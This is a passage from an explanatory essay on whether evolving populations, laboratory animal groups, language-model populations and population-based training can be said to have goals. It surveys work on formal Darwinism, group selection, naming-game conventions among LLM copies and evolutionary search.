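These successes concern members that do well given what the others are doing. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to prove that this way of thinking is sound in general. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) describes his "formal Darwinism" project as an attempt to show that the link between selection and optimisation is a fundamental fact about a class of selection processes rather than a coincidence in a special case. The proof is meant to cover finite and infinite populations, traits that depend on one gene or many, and constant and unpredictable environments.

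Grafen connects two pieces of mathematics. One is an equation for the change in gene frequencies, based on Price's. The other describes an individual that has a range of possible behaviours and picks the one with the highest fitness. He proves that if every individual is already doing the best it can, selection changes no gene frequencies and no possible new variant would spread. He also proves the converse. These results would justify attributing as-if agency to the members of a population but not to the population itself, since a population of defectors can be at equilibrium with every member doing its best and average fitness at its lowest.

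The links describe a population at rest, but they don't prove that a population will reach that state. Genetics can also keep the best type from taking over. Suppose that a gene has two versions, and that members with one copy of each leave 1.2 offspring while those with two copies of the same version leave 1.0. Under random mating, the population settles with the two versions equally common. Selection then no longer changes their frequencies, but half of all newborns still have two copies of the same version, because the best type doesn't breed true. Gyllenberg and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a mutation could arise that produces the best type whatever the other genes are, but they admit that nobody can say for which traits this is realistic.

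According to Wilson, Okasha discusses Grafen's project together with Fisher's theorem and concludes that theory doesn't justify the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness. Each model in which it does so makes restrictive assumptions that don't always hold. Okasha therefore thinks that biologists need evidence, case by case, to justify their belief that organisms are well adapted. He can consistently treat most organisms as agents, because he bases that on the fact that their traits work together. On his view, though, a biologist can't infer that a particular bird acts as if maximising its fitness just from the fact that birds evolved.

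### Bet-hedging

Sometimes a strategy does not seem to belong to any single member of a population. For example, some desert plants produce seeds that germinate at different times, so that one drought cannot kill them all. Biologists call this bet-hedging.

Suppose that wet and dry seasons alternate and that each member of a population is either a wet-season or a dry-season type. Each type leaves 2.0 offspring in its own season and 0.4 in the other. A genotype that produces only the wet-season type doubles in one season and shrinks to 40 per cent in the next, so its numbers are multiplied by 0.8 every two seasons. After ten seasons, it is at 0.8^5, or 0.33, of its original size. The same is true of a genotype that produces only the dry-season type. A genotype that produces half of each grows by a factor of (2.0 + 0.4)/2 = 1.2 every season and reaches 6.2 times its original size after ten.

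Averaged over the two seasons, a member of either type leaves 1.2 offspring, so this average doesn't explain why the mixture does better. Growth multiplies from season to season, so the relevant average is the geometric mean, which is √(2.0 × 0.4), or about 0.89, for a pure genotype and 1.2 for the mixed one.

Each member is entirely one type or the other, so its own type is not a hedge. A parent with a hundred seeds could hedge by making about fifty of each type, and then the strategy would belong to a member. But in this example the average parent leaves only 1.2 offspring, so few parents have offspring of both types. Each member has a genetic rule that makes its offspring equally likely to be either type, but the mixture exists only across the carriers of that genotype as a group.

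The genotype and the lineage can also differ. If the same mutation arises in two unrelated members, there is one genotype but two lineages, and each lineage spreads its own risk. A lineage with only one living member has not yet spread its risk, and it may die out if that member is the wrong type for the season. So it seems best to attribute the rule to the genotype, while the lineage benefits once it has enough members.

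One way to attribute the strategy to members is to compare each one with the average in its season, but this can make a type look successful when its share of the population isn't growing. In a population of wet-season types, a dry-season member leaves a fifth of the average number of offspring in a wet season and five times the average in a dry one. These figures average 2.6, well above the 1 that an average member would score. Yet a line of dry-season types would have the same share after one wet and one dry season as it had before, because a fifth times five is one.

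It is therefore reasonable to describe the lineage as an as-if agent. Treating it as a gambler that wants steady growth gives correct predictions, for example that selection would favour a mixture with seven eighths wet-season types if three seasons in four were wet. The rule that produces the mixture also has a selected purpose, if it spread because it saved earlier lineages from bad seasons. But a gambler who noticed that the seasons alternate would stop hedging and produce the right type every time, growing 1,024-fold in ten seasons instead of 6.2-fold. The lineage can do this only if a mutation happens to make its members respond to some sign of the coming season.

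### Genes as players in a learning game

In *Algorithms, games, and evolution*, Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2014) instead describe selection in sexual populations as a game between genes that learn. The genes learn by the multiplicative weights update algorithm, which computer scientists use to combine advice from several experts. The algorithm starts by giving every expert the same weight. After each round, it multiplies each expert's weight by a number that is larger the better the advice was, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Papadimitriou (2014), a co-author of the theory, explains in a set of slides that in the long run this does about as well as following the best expert from the start.

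Selection among the copiers works the same way. Each generation multiplies the fast type's share by 1.1 and the slow type's by 1.0, then rescales the shares so they sum to 1. *Making the most of potential* shows that the simplest version of the algorithm is exactly the equation biologists use for such cases.

In sexual reproduction, offspring get some genes from each parent, so whole combinations of genes are not copied together. Chastain and colleagues treat each gene as a player and its alleles (versions of the gene) as the player's possible moves. An allele's frequency in the population is the probability that the player makes that move. All the players get the same payoff, the fitness of the organism. They argued that if fitness differences are small, each gene's allele frequencies change just as the move probabilities of a player using the algorithm would. Livnat said in Quanta Magazine's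 *The Game Theory of Life* (2014) that the work was about genes and the genetic make-up of a population, not the behaviour of individuals.

Chastain and colleagues also claimed that each gene maximises the sum of its total expected fitness over all generations so far and a measure of the diversity of its alleles. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, confirmed the connection with the algorithm and corrected the rest. Chastain and colleagues had assumed that the alleles of different genes stay statistically independent. In one of Meir and Parkes's examples, a pair of alleles ends up in 9.4 per cent of members after one generation of selection and mating, whereas independence would give 8.8 per cent. Meir and Parkes proved a version of the result that needs neither independence nor small fitness differences, but it covers only the frequencies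 of single alleles from one generation to the next, not those of whole combinations.

Their other correction, which matters more for goals, is that the algorithm guarantees low regret. Regret is how much better a player would have done by making the same move throughout. Meir and Parkes show that a gene's average regret is at most s² + ln(n)/T, where s is the largest difference between any organism's fitness and 1, n is the number of alleles and T is the number of generations. With two alleles, s = 0.01 and a thousand generations, this bound is less than 0.001.

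But regret also disappears when a population gets stuck. In the lineage on the lower of two peaks, changing either gene alone would not have improved fitness, so both have zero regret, even though the population lacks the best combination. Meir and Parkes conclude that the result guarantees only that the population settles down, and that it may settle on the worst of the local peaks. In their simulations of a thousand random sets of fitnesses for two genes, one with eight alleles and one with five, most populations did not reach the best combination.

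Edhan and Hellman (2025), in *Game changing mutation*, note that Chastain and colleagues did not prove that fitness steadily rises or that the population settles. Edhan and Hellman prove both for a model in which fitnesses are fixed and alleles stay independent. There, an asexual population that already contains every combination of alleles reaches the best one, while a sexual population reaches a local peak. Mathematicians have constructed examples without this independence in which a sexual population never settles, even though each combination has a fixed fitness.

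The players in this game are odd candidates for having goals. Each player is a position in the genome, rather than an organism or an allele. Its "strategy" is a set of allele frequencies across the whole population, which is also its only record of the past. Describing it as a learner is still useful, because it let Meir and Parkes apply theorems about learning to populations. But the regret it minimises is the difference between two sums, and nothing in the population computes either sum.

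### From a maximised quantity to a goal

*Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) goes further and proposes the basic principle that every evolving system minimises some loss function, a number that measures how badly a learner is doing. The paper acknowledges that this might appear almost trivial. If any function that fits the outcome will do, we can invent one after seeing where evolution ended. But if the function must depend only on the population's make-up and fall until evolution stops, a population that keeps cycling through rock, paper and scissors is a counterexample.

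A genuine optimisation principle is better evidence of directed behaviour. Gyllenberg and colleagues prove that, under such a principle, if organisms breed true, every successful mutant has a higher score than the residents and replaces them. The population should therefore reach the same type from any starting point, if mutations can produce it. If mutations are always small, the population may stop at a local peak. However, a ball in a bowl also minimises its height, so maximising or minimising a quantity is enough for having a goal only in this weak sense. The theorems also do not show whether any member represents a goal, because they depend only on how many offspring each type leaves.

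The mathematics also doesn't identify a single quantity as the goal. Suppose that crowding keeps the number of copiers constant by killing fast and slow members at the same rate. As the fast type replaces the slow type, the share of members that crowding kills rises from almost none to one in eleven. Evolution in this population therefore maximises both the copying rate and the death rate, as it does in a more general case that Gyllenberg and colleagues describe. We can distinguish these two quantities by moving the copiers to a vessel so large that crowding kills none of them. The fast type still spreads, so its spread doesn't depend on the deaths.

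The prisoner's dilemma similarly separates "spread the fast type" from "raise the average rate", which no experiment on the copiers could do. Defectors leave more offspring than cooperators, so selection spreads them even though they lower the average. If selection has the same goal in both populations, that goal can't be a high average. It could only be the spread of whichever type leaves more copies at the time, which is what selection is.

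## Controlled experiments on groups and lineages

George Williams distinguished a herd of fast deer from a fast herd of deer. In a herd of fast deer, speed spread because it helped each fast deer escape wolves. The herd loses fewer members as a result, but that benefit is only the sum of what the individuals gain, and it played no part in the evolution of speed. A fast herd has some feature that spread because herds with it did better than herds without it. Either kind of herd could thrive, so an experimenter who wants to attribute a purpose to a group has to find out why the feature spread.

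### Altruists who lose in both groups and gain overall

Altruism is a useful test because altruists leave fewer offspring than other members of their group. Suppose a population consists of two groups of 100, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. If a fraction p of a group are altruists, each altruist leaves 5p offspring and every other member leaves 5p + 1.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
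|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists and others at the start | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 | 100 and 100 |
| Offspring per altruist and per other member | 4 and 5 | 1 and 2 | 3.4 and 2.6 |
| Offspring of altruists and of others | 320 and 100 | 20 and 160 | 340 and 260 |
| Altruists' share before and after | 80% and 76% | 20% and 11% | 50% and 57% |

The share of altruists falls within each group but rises overall, because most altruists live among other altruists and the first group grows much faster. *Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) uses the Price equation to split this kind of change into selection between groups and selection within groups. Selection between groups is the covariance between a group's average number of offspring and its share of altruists. Here it adds 12 percentage points, while selection within groups subtracts 5.3.

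The gain depends on the groups continuing to differ in their share of altruists. If they never mix, the altruists' overall share peaks at about 64 per cent in the third generation and then falls towards zero. If the first generation's offspring mix and form new groups with 57 per cent altruists in each, the share drops to 49 per cent in the next generation. If the original groups had contained 70 and 30 altruists, the share would have fallen to 48 per cent straight away.

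But this split doesn't separate fast deer from fast herds. Suppose one group has 80 fast copiers and 20 slow ones, and another has 20 fast and 80 slow. The fast type's overall share rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent, and the formula attributes 36 per cent of that rise to selection between groups, although no copier affects any other. Gardner (2017), in *Group Selection*, describes an alternative, contextual analysis, which counts only the effect of the group's character on each individual's fitness. By this method there is no group selection among the copiers, since a fast copier does equally well in either group. Among the altruists, group selection adds 15 points and individual selection subtracts 8.3. Gardner and Grafen acknowledge the problem with the first method but still prefer it as a definition of group selection.

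### Beetles and hens

Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, selected whole populations of flour beetles. Every 37 days, he favoured the populations with the most adults in one treatment and those with the fewest in another. He also tested how selection among individual beetles affected population size. After nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that Wade's groups responded to selection in both directions even though he had formed them at random, whereas individual selection was not effective.

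The selection for large populations appears to have worked against selection among individuals. Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and young, which can benefit the beetle that does it while keeping the population small.

Hens in shared cages can also do well at the expense of their cagemates, by pecking and sometimes killing them. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a selection experiment on White Leghorns that began in 1982. Muir housed hens with the same father together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Between the second and sixth generations, yearly mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent, about the same as the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens caged alone.

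The number of eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mainly because hens survived longer. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days of the year, while the laying rate of living hens rose by only about 30 per cent. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

Muir's unselected hens lived alone, so his experiment couldn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages in the later years. Craig and Muir (1996), in a companion paper of the same title, compared selected, unselected and commercial hens in single cages and in cages of twelve. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, recall that the group-selected birds had nearly perfect plumage and few deaths. Individually selected birds pulled out one another's feathers, died more often and laid fewer eggs.

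The quail experiment was better controlled, with the same feed, crowding and intensity of selection in both treatments. Muir and colleagues selected for weight at 43 days and recorded a weight of zero for any bird that had died. In one treatment, the 16 birds in each cage had the same father, while in the other, no two birds in a cage did. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages but only 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed ones.

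The researchers ranked each bird by a score based on its own weight and its relatives' weights. When relatives shared a cage, the score reflected how well the whole cage had done. A bird that left its cage-mates alone therefore got some credit for their growth, and those cage-mates were likely to carry the same genes for this behavior.

These experiments show that selection can quickly change what groups are like. They are much weaker evidence that the groups had goals. Wade's beetle populations evolved to be larger or smaller depending on which he kept, so the goal was his. The quail breeders wanted heavier birds in both treatments, but the response was ten times as large in one as in the other. To predict what would evolve, we therefore need to know the selection criterion and not just the breeder's goal.

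The hens' peaceful behaviour has a selected purpose, because it spread by keeping earlier cages of hens alive and laying. To show that the line also has directed behaviour, experimenters would have to put aggressive hens back into it, stop selecting between cages, and see whether it became peaceful again.

### When a group counts as an adapted unit

Gardner and Grafen wanted to know when it is justified to treat a group as an agent that tries to leave as many offspring as possible. They extended Grafen's work on individuals to groups, using six links between selection and optimal behaviour:

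1. If every group is doing as well as possible, no gene is expected to change in frequency.
2. In that situation, no rare new variant can spread either.
3. If every group falls short by the same amount, the genes already present again stay at the same frequencies.
4. In that situation, at least one new variant could spread.
5. If some groups do better than others, each gene changes according to its covariance with the groups' success.
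6. If no gene is changing and no new variant could spread, every group is doing as well as possible.

All six links hold for groups of genetically identical members, because there is no variation within the group for selection to act on. When members differ but all have the same expected number of offspring, the fourth and sixth links fail and the other four hold. Suppose a colony would do better with a new kind of forager and a new kind of guard, but neither is any use alone. The two mutations may never occur in the same colony, so the population can remain without the improvement. In a group of clones, one genotype that produces both kinds of worker would be enough.

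If members differ both in their genes and in their expected success, none of the six links is guaranteed. This is true of the two groups of altruists, so Gardner and Grafen would not call altruism there a group adaptation, even though selection between groups spread it. They criticise Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson for treating any response to selection between groups as a group adaptation. Like Williams with his deer, they also distinguish a group adaptation from a feature that helps the group incidentally.

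No species meets these conditions perfectly. Gardner and Grafen reply that the theory of individual adaptation also has idealised assumptions. They add that honeybee colonies come close to meeting the conditions because workers eat one another's eggs, which nearly removes competition among them. But on their account this egg-eating can't be a group adaptation, because it has to exist before the colony counts as a unit. They think it evolved because it benefited each worker's own relatives.

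Their theory allows some members to become sterile workers, but it assumes that members don't yet belong to separate classes when they are counted in each generation. This assumption is awkward because biologists most often use the word "superorganism" for insect colonies with distinct queens and workers. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extend the theory to such colonies. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* re-examines when the links hold and distinguishes two ways of understanding them that have different implications.

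Muir's hens come close to meeting the second set of conditions because he kept or rejected each family as a whole, so a hen could not improve her chances of being chosen by outdoing her cage-mates. But Muir removed this competition himself, and commercial hens selected one by one would not meet the conditions. Even where all six links hold, they justify only treating the group as if it were an agent. Gardner and Grafen say the choice of what the group maximises is largely arbitrary, and they chose the group's expected number of offspring to match earlier writing about superorganisms.

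### Bacteria that had to keep switching

In the lineage stuck on the lower of two peaks, what a mutation might lead to later could not help it spread. Barnett, Meister and Rainey, in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), tested whether selection could still favour lineages that are good at producing useful mutations. They used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, the mat-forming bacterium in Veit's example of cheats. Cellulose holds its mats together. Mutants that make no cellulose do well in a mat, but they use up the oxygen in the liquid, which favours mat-formers again.

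Barnett and colleagues ran a three-year experiment on four separate populations of eight lineages each. Each lineage started in a glass vial as a single mat-forming type, which makes cellulose. After six days, the researchers spread a diluted sample on a plate and looked for colonies that made no cellulose. They used one such colony to start the next vial, and three days later they looked for colonies that had gone back to making cellulose. The lineage therefore had to produce the other type by a new mutation at each step. If it failed, it went extinct and was replaced by a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

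In two populations, lineages with faulty DNA repair took over, and genome-wide mutation rates rose about 300-fold and 350-fold. Another population died out after every lineage failed at the 48th switch. In the remaining population, the overall mutation rate did not change, but a single site became extremely prone to mutation.

The site is in a gene that limits cellulose production and contains the seven-letter DNA sequence GGTGCCC. The strands of DNA sometimes slip during copying, which adds a second copy of the sequence. Cells read a gene three letters at a time, so adding seven letters garbles the rest of the gene and the cell starts making cellulose. Another slip can make the gene readable again by removing the extra copy. Adding two more copies can also do this, because the total addition is then 21 letters, a multiple of three. The more copies there are, the more easily the DNA slips.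 With five extra copies, slips were more than 10,000 times as frequent as in the ancestor. After changes of this kind became common, the proportion of lineages that went extinct at each switch fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

By the 41st switch, 24 mutations had occurred in the gene or the DNA just in front of it, alternately disabling the gene and restoring its effect. Some restored it by making the cell read the damaged gene more often, eventually 30 times as much as the ancestor did. Frequent reading makes DNA more likely to mutate, so these mutations also made the first slip more likely. Each of the 24 mutations spread because it was useful to the cell at the time.

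Barnett and colleagues write that mutation in these bacteria "appears to anticipate future environmental change", but they still call natural selection a blind process and don't mean that a cell can tell what is coming. The site is always prone to slip, so a vial of either type soon contains some cells of the other. The switching looks like foresight because the same two tests kept alternating. Lineages that were slow to switch went extinct, and the survivors inherited DNA that earlier tests had shaped.

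A second experiment shows the lack of real foresight more clearly. The researchers started 32 lineages from a type with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller, and required a switch every day. Most lineages passed the first test by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed the next day because they could not switch back in time without it. The survivors descended from lineages that had gained copies, and after ten switches they had eight extra copies on average. An agent that knew about the second test would have kept the extra copy, whereas selection only removed the lineages that had lost it.

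The error-prone site is the best evidence so far of a selected purpose at the level of lineages. It spread because it saved earlier lineages from extinction, and Barnett and colleagues calculate that all four populations would have died out early if successful lineages had not replaced failed ones. The design also made a lineage resemble an organism, because each vial started from a single colony, much as an animal starts from a single fertilised egg. Cells that competed well in one vial would therefore die out unless their lineage could switch.

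However, the site evolved in only one of four populations, so it is unclear how often this would happen. Barnett and colleagues describe their selection regime as contrived and think such strict conditions are rare in nature, except perhaps among microbes that must keep evading an immune system. Such microbes do have many error-prone sites of the same kind.

Lineages can also recover a lost ability without any selection between lineages. In a 2015 experiment, the biologist Tiffany Taylor and her colleagues deleted the gene that *P. fluorescens* needs to switch on its flagella, the tails it swims with. Once the bacteria had used up the food around them, any cell that could swim had a great advantage, and swimmers appeared within days. The bacteria regained their flagella by nearly the same route each time. One mutation greatly increased the activity of a protein that normally controls the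 use of nitrogen, and a second redirected that protein to the genes for flagella.

The bacteria recovered from a disturbance, which nobody saw the rails of Aldabra do. But they may have kept taking the same route because few others were available. To find out whether another route would also work, an experimenter would have to block that one and see whether the bacteria still became able to swim.

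### Language models that settle on a letter

A population can also acquire a preference without any of its members dying or reproducing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had copies of a language model play a naming game, usually in populations of 24. In each game, two members each chose a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each member could see only its own last five games. The instructions didn't mention a population, and members earned no points for agreement across the population.

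Populations of all four models tested nevertheless settled on a single letter, and those of three models did so within about 15 rounds. Some letters won much more often than others, even when members had shown no preference for them at the start. For example, populations of a Llama 3.1 model favoured M over Q, although the model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time when it had no earlier games to remember, which is not significantly different from half.

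Ashery and colleagues traced the preference to the members' third game. A member nearly always keeps a letter that has just matched and drops one that has just failed, so the second choice is still balanced between M and Q. But a member that has failed with M and then Q chooses M 85 per cent of the time, while one that has failed with Q and then M chooses Q only 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, M gets 56 per cent of the third choices. Members then meet M more often in successful games, which makes them even more likely to choose it.

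The members therefore do have a bias, but it only shows once they have something to remember. Ashery and colleagues say that a collective bias isn't easy to deduce from isolated agents, but it can be deduced from their table of one model's choices after each history. Testing only the first choice would miss it, which is a good reason to test models with realistic histories as well as in groups.

The researchers also tried to overturn an established letter by adding members that always chose the other one. In one case, a single such member in a population of 48 (2 per cent) was enough. In another, it took 67 per cent. Llama 3.1 populations that had agreed on Q switched to M without any such members. These models are now old, and their results differed so much that we can't assume newer ones would behave the same way.

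Llama 3.1 populations tend towards M whether they start mixed or in complete agreement on Q. This is directed behaviour, but a marble in a bowl shows it too. The instructions told each member to earn points for itself, and everyone would earn just as many if they all chose Q. No earlier populations were kept for choosing M, so the preference has no selected purpose for the population either.

### Coordination beyond the members

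When a team of language models does well, researchers often say that it is more than the sum of its parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that such statements need a proper test, and uses a study by Christoph Riedl as an example. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Riedl had ten copies of GPT-4.1 guess whole numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The copies didn't know how many others there were or what they had guessed. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react in the same way, the total swings from one side of the target to the other, so they have to react differently from one another without communicating.

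One of Riedl's tests measures how much better the group's current error predicts its next error than the members' separate guesses do. The score is

I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next),

where V is the group's error, Xₖ is member k's guess, and I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

For a simpler example, suppose that pairs of members show heads or tails at random, except that matching pairs always keep matching and differing pairs always keep differing. We can predict whether a pair will match next time from whether it matches now, which is worth 1 bit if half the pairs match. Either member's coin alone provides no information about this, so the score is 1. Now suppose that both members always show the same face and never change it, and that V is that face. Each coin alone provides the full 1 bit, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1. A negative score can therefore mean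 that members duplicate one another's information.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. The first only explained the game, the second also gave each member a persona with a name, occupation and personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other members might do. The typical score, after corrections for bias, was above zero under all three. But when groups were tested individually, only about 3.5 per cent passed at the 5 per cent level, no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling many groups, so we can infer little from it about any particular one.

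Members with personas settled into more distinct roles, especially if they were also told to think about the others. The guesses of three members together helped to predict the group's next error only with that last instruction, and even then they did no better than the best pair among them. The proportion of groups that hit the target didn't differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Riedl found that groups succeeded more often when their members both shared information and complemented one another, but he warns that these qualities develop alongside success, so it is hard to say which causes which.

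Riedl describes the groups whose members thought about one another as goal-directed. They had a goal in the sense that their members were working towards a target, but Riedl had set that target and told every member to aim for it. His measures show how the members' guesses fit together. A high score would not show that the group had a further goal of its own, since the pairs of coins get a perfect score and have no goals. Riedl also says that a high score doesn't imply sophisticated cognition, because the same structure appears in simple systems such as the spread of a contagion.

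To find a goal that belongs to a population, an experimenter would need a case in which the population pursues something that its members' own goals and habits don't explain. The experimenter could test for this in the naming game by replacing the members with models that respond to Q and M in exactly the same way. If populations still moved to M, something besides the members' habits would be causing the shift. If they chose Q and M equally often, as we would expect from the table of individual choices, the result would give no reason to attribute a goal to the population.

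## Evidence from evolutionary search and population-based training

Biologists usually have to infer what selection has favoured from the traits that spread. In evolutionary search, a programmer writes the selection criterion as a score, and a computer uses it to decide which candidates to copy. We can therefore compare the criterion directly with what the programmer wanted and with what each candidate does.

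### Whose goal the score expresses

The best-known kind of evolutionary search is the genetic algorithm. Suppose a programmer wants a short route for a van that has to visit 20 addresses, which it could do in about 2.4 billion billion different orders. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Generate a few hundred routes at random.
2. Score each route by its length.
3. Copy the shortest routes and delete the longest.
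4. Alter the copies, by swapping two addresses or joining part of one route to part of another, then go back to step 2.

The programmer has a represented goal, because she wanted a short route before she wrote any code. The routes are lists that do nothing, so they have no directed behaviour. But parts of a route can have a selected purpose. If nearly every surviving route visits two neighbouring houses in a row, this is because earlier routes that did so were shorter and the computer copied them.

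The procedure shows directed behaviour. It arrives at a fairly short route from almost any random start, and recovers if someone scrambles half the routes. Because it measures every candidate before it copies any, it is closer to having a represented goal than selection among the fast copiers, which consisted only of copying. But the formula in step 2 only gives the length of an existing route, and the procedure never favours a long route because a shorter one might come from it.

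Suppose the programmer forgets to stop step 4 from deleting addresses. The search will move towards a route with no addresses, which has a length of zero, and the van will stay in the depot. This route gets the best possible score but is useless to the programmer, because the score expresses her goal only as well as she specified it.

### Scoring a cloud of copies

An evolution strategy, in the version most common in machine learning, keeps a single set of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. In each round, the computer makes many copies, adds random noise to each, and scores them all. It then moves the original numbers towards the copies that scored well and throws the copies away. The quantity it tries to raise is

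J(θ) = E[ F(θ + σε) ],

where θ is the original set of numbers, ε is the noise, σ is the size of the noise, F is the score of one copy and E is the average over all the copies that the noise could produce.

To decide which way to change θ, the computer averages the noise, weighting each copy's noise by its score. For example, suppose θ is a single number and there are two copies. One has noise of +0.1 and scores 8, and the other has noise of −0.1 and scores 6. The weighted average is (8 × 0.1 − 6 × 0.1)/2 = +0.1, so the computer raises θ.

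J is an average over the cloud of copies, so the procedure may not end up at the best individual. Suppose the score is 10 on a narrow peak, 6 on a broad plateau and zero everywhere else. Suppose also that a cloud centred on the peak has 30 per cent of its copies on it, for an average of 3, while a cloud centred on the plateau has 95 per cent of its copies on it, for an average of 5.7. If the average rises all the way from the peak to the plateau, the procedure will move to the plateau, even though every copy there scores lower than the original did on the peak. Mutation favours flat regions in nature for a similar reason, an effect known as "survival of the flattest".

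The outcome depends on the size of the noise. If the programmer reduced the noise until more than 60 per cent of the peak's cloud landed on the peak, the peak would have the higher average, since a cloud on the plateau can average at most 6. Someone who described the procedure as trying to raise the cloud's average would predict this, while someone who described it as looking for the best individual would wrongly expect it to stay on the peak at either noise level. So the as-if description that predicts best here refers to a property of the whole population.

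It would still be odd to attribute this goal to the copies, since each lasts for a single round and has no influence on the others, or to the cloud, which does nothing. Only the rule for updating the original weights steers the search. The result suits a programmer who wants to round off the weights to save memory, because a network on the plateau will still work afterwards, but the method is wrong for one who wants the single highest score.

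Since 2025, researchers have also used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. The method suits these models because it needs only a score for the answers of each slightly altered copy, not a calculation of how every weight affected the score. The search produces a model whose altered copies do well on average, which isn't necessarily the highest-scoring model it tried.

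### Scoring an archive

Quality-diversity search keeps an archive of candidates that are good in different ways. An engineer who wants a four-legged robot to walk could sort gaits into types by which legs they use most, and keep the best gait found for each type. Researchers often score the search by adding up the scores of everything in the archive.

Suppose the archive holds three types of gait, which cover 10, 9 and 8 metres in a minute, for a total of 27. The computer tries a new gait that hops on two legs and covers only 3 metres. No earlier gait was of this type, so the computer keeps it and the total rises to 30. It then tries one that covers 9.5 metres, more than three times as far as the hopping gait, but discards it because the 10-metre gait uses the legs in the same way and is faster. If the robot later breaks a leg, the hopping gait may be the only one that still works.

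The total belongs to the archive in a way that average fitness doesn't belong to the fast copiers. We can calculate a copier's fitness without looking at the other copiers, but what a gait adds to the total depends on which gaits the archive already holds. The archive also recovers after a disturbance, since the search would tend to fill the gap again if someone deleted the hopping gaits. Quality-diversity search is therefore a good example of behaviour directed towards a property of a population. The gaits contribute to that property although none of them is directed at variety, and the engineer chose the types because she wanted variety.

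### Population-based training

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce a training loss, a number that measures the network's errors. The programmer also has to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of those steps. Good settings are hard to guess, and the best ones can change during training.

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training (PBT), which adjusts the settings by selection. PBT starts with perhaps 20 to 80 networks that have different weights and settings. Each network trains by gradient descent for a while, and the computer then measures how well it does at whatever the programmer cares about. In one version, a network in the bottom fifth of the population receives the weights and settings of a random network from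 the top fifth. The computer multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 before training continues.

One of the method's main attractions is that the training loss can differ from the measure used to decide which networks to replace. In one experiment, the researchers trained 32 networks to translate English into German. People judge such systems partly by their BLEU score, which counts words and phrases shared with a human translation, but gradient descent usually can't optimize this score directly. So each network learned from its training loss but was kept or replaced according to its BLEU score. The best network scored 22.65 on the test, compared with 22.30 for a network whose settings experts had carefully tuned by hand.

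A toy example from the same paper shows how the two levels interact. The aim is to maximise

Q = 1.2 − (x² + y²),

which is highest, at 1.2, when x and y are both zero. Two members start at x = y = 0.9, where Q is −0.42. The training measure of one member mentions only x, and that of the other mentions only y. If they train separately, the first ends at x = 0 with y still at 0.9, so its Q is 0.39, and the second does equally well the other way round. Jaderberg and colleagues then let the weaker member copy the position of the better one every four steps and slightly change its own direction. The pair now reached the top. Most of the gain came from the copying, and the changes of direction added only a little.

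Neither member was training to maximise Q, but the researchers had written a replacement rule that compared the members by Q. We could say that the population reached a goal that none of its members had, though that goal came from the researchers. The example supports attributing directed behaviour to the population together with the rule.

The selecting process is also hard to locate exactly. PBT needs no central program to run the selection, because each worker, the program that trains one network, uses the other workers' results to determine whether to replace its own network. But this happens in the worker's code, and the network it trains plays no part in the decision.

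When population-based training is used on video games, a network that happens to find a reward early gets copied, and the rest of the population then benefits from its discovery. Some of a surviving lineage's success may therefore be due to luck rather than its settings.

### Cutting the learning rate too soon

Jaderberg and colleagues called PBT greedy, meaning that it favours whatever works best at the moment. The learning rate is the clearest example. A high rate keeps the weights changing by large amounts, which helps the network find better regions but lowers its current score. When the rate falls, the weights settle and the score rises almost at once. Good hand-made schedules therefore keep the rate high for much of training and cut it later. A network whose rate falls early gains a temporary lead, so PBT copies it over networks that would have done better in the end.

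Population-based training (PBT) can find hyperparameter schedules that perform much worse than a hand-tuned one. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) had 50 workers train networks to recognise objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. New networks trained with PBT's schedules averaged 71.7 per cent accuracy on the test images, compared with 76.6 per cent for a hand-tuned schedule.

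Their remedy, FIRE PBT, judges some of the networks by their potential to improve. It divides the 50 workers into 18 evaluators and four groups of eight. One group works like ordinary PBT. In the others, an evaluator copies a network and trains the copy with the settings of the next group, and the network's fitness depends on how fast the copy improves. A network with a high learning rate and a poor current score can therefore survive if its copies improve quickly once the rate falls. The schedules from this method gave 76.5 per cent accuracy.

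In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) chose to wait for results rather than predict them. They divided 32 simulated robots into four groups of eight and made replacements every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million training steps, depending on the group. A weak robot can copy both the weights and the settings of a better one from a group with less frequent replacement, but only the weights of one from a group with more frequent replacement. This keeps learning rates that have fallen too early from spreading to the slower groups.

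They compared this method with ordinary PBT and with random search, in which 32 robots start with random settings and never copy one another. The table gives typical rewards for the best robot on one of the five tasks, a two-legged walker.

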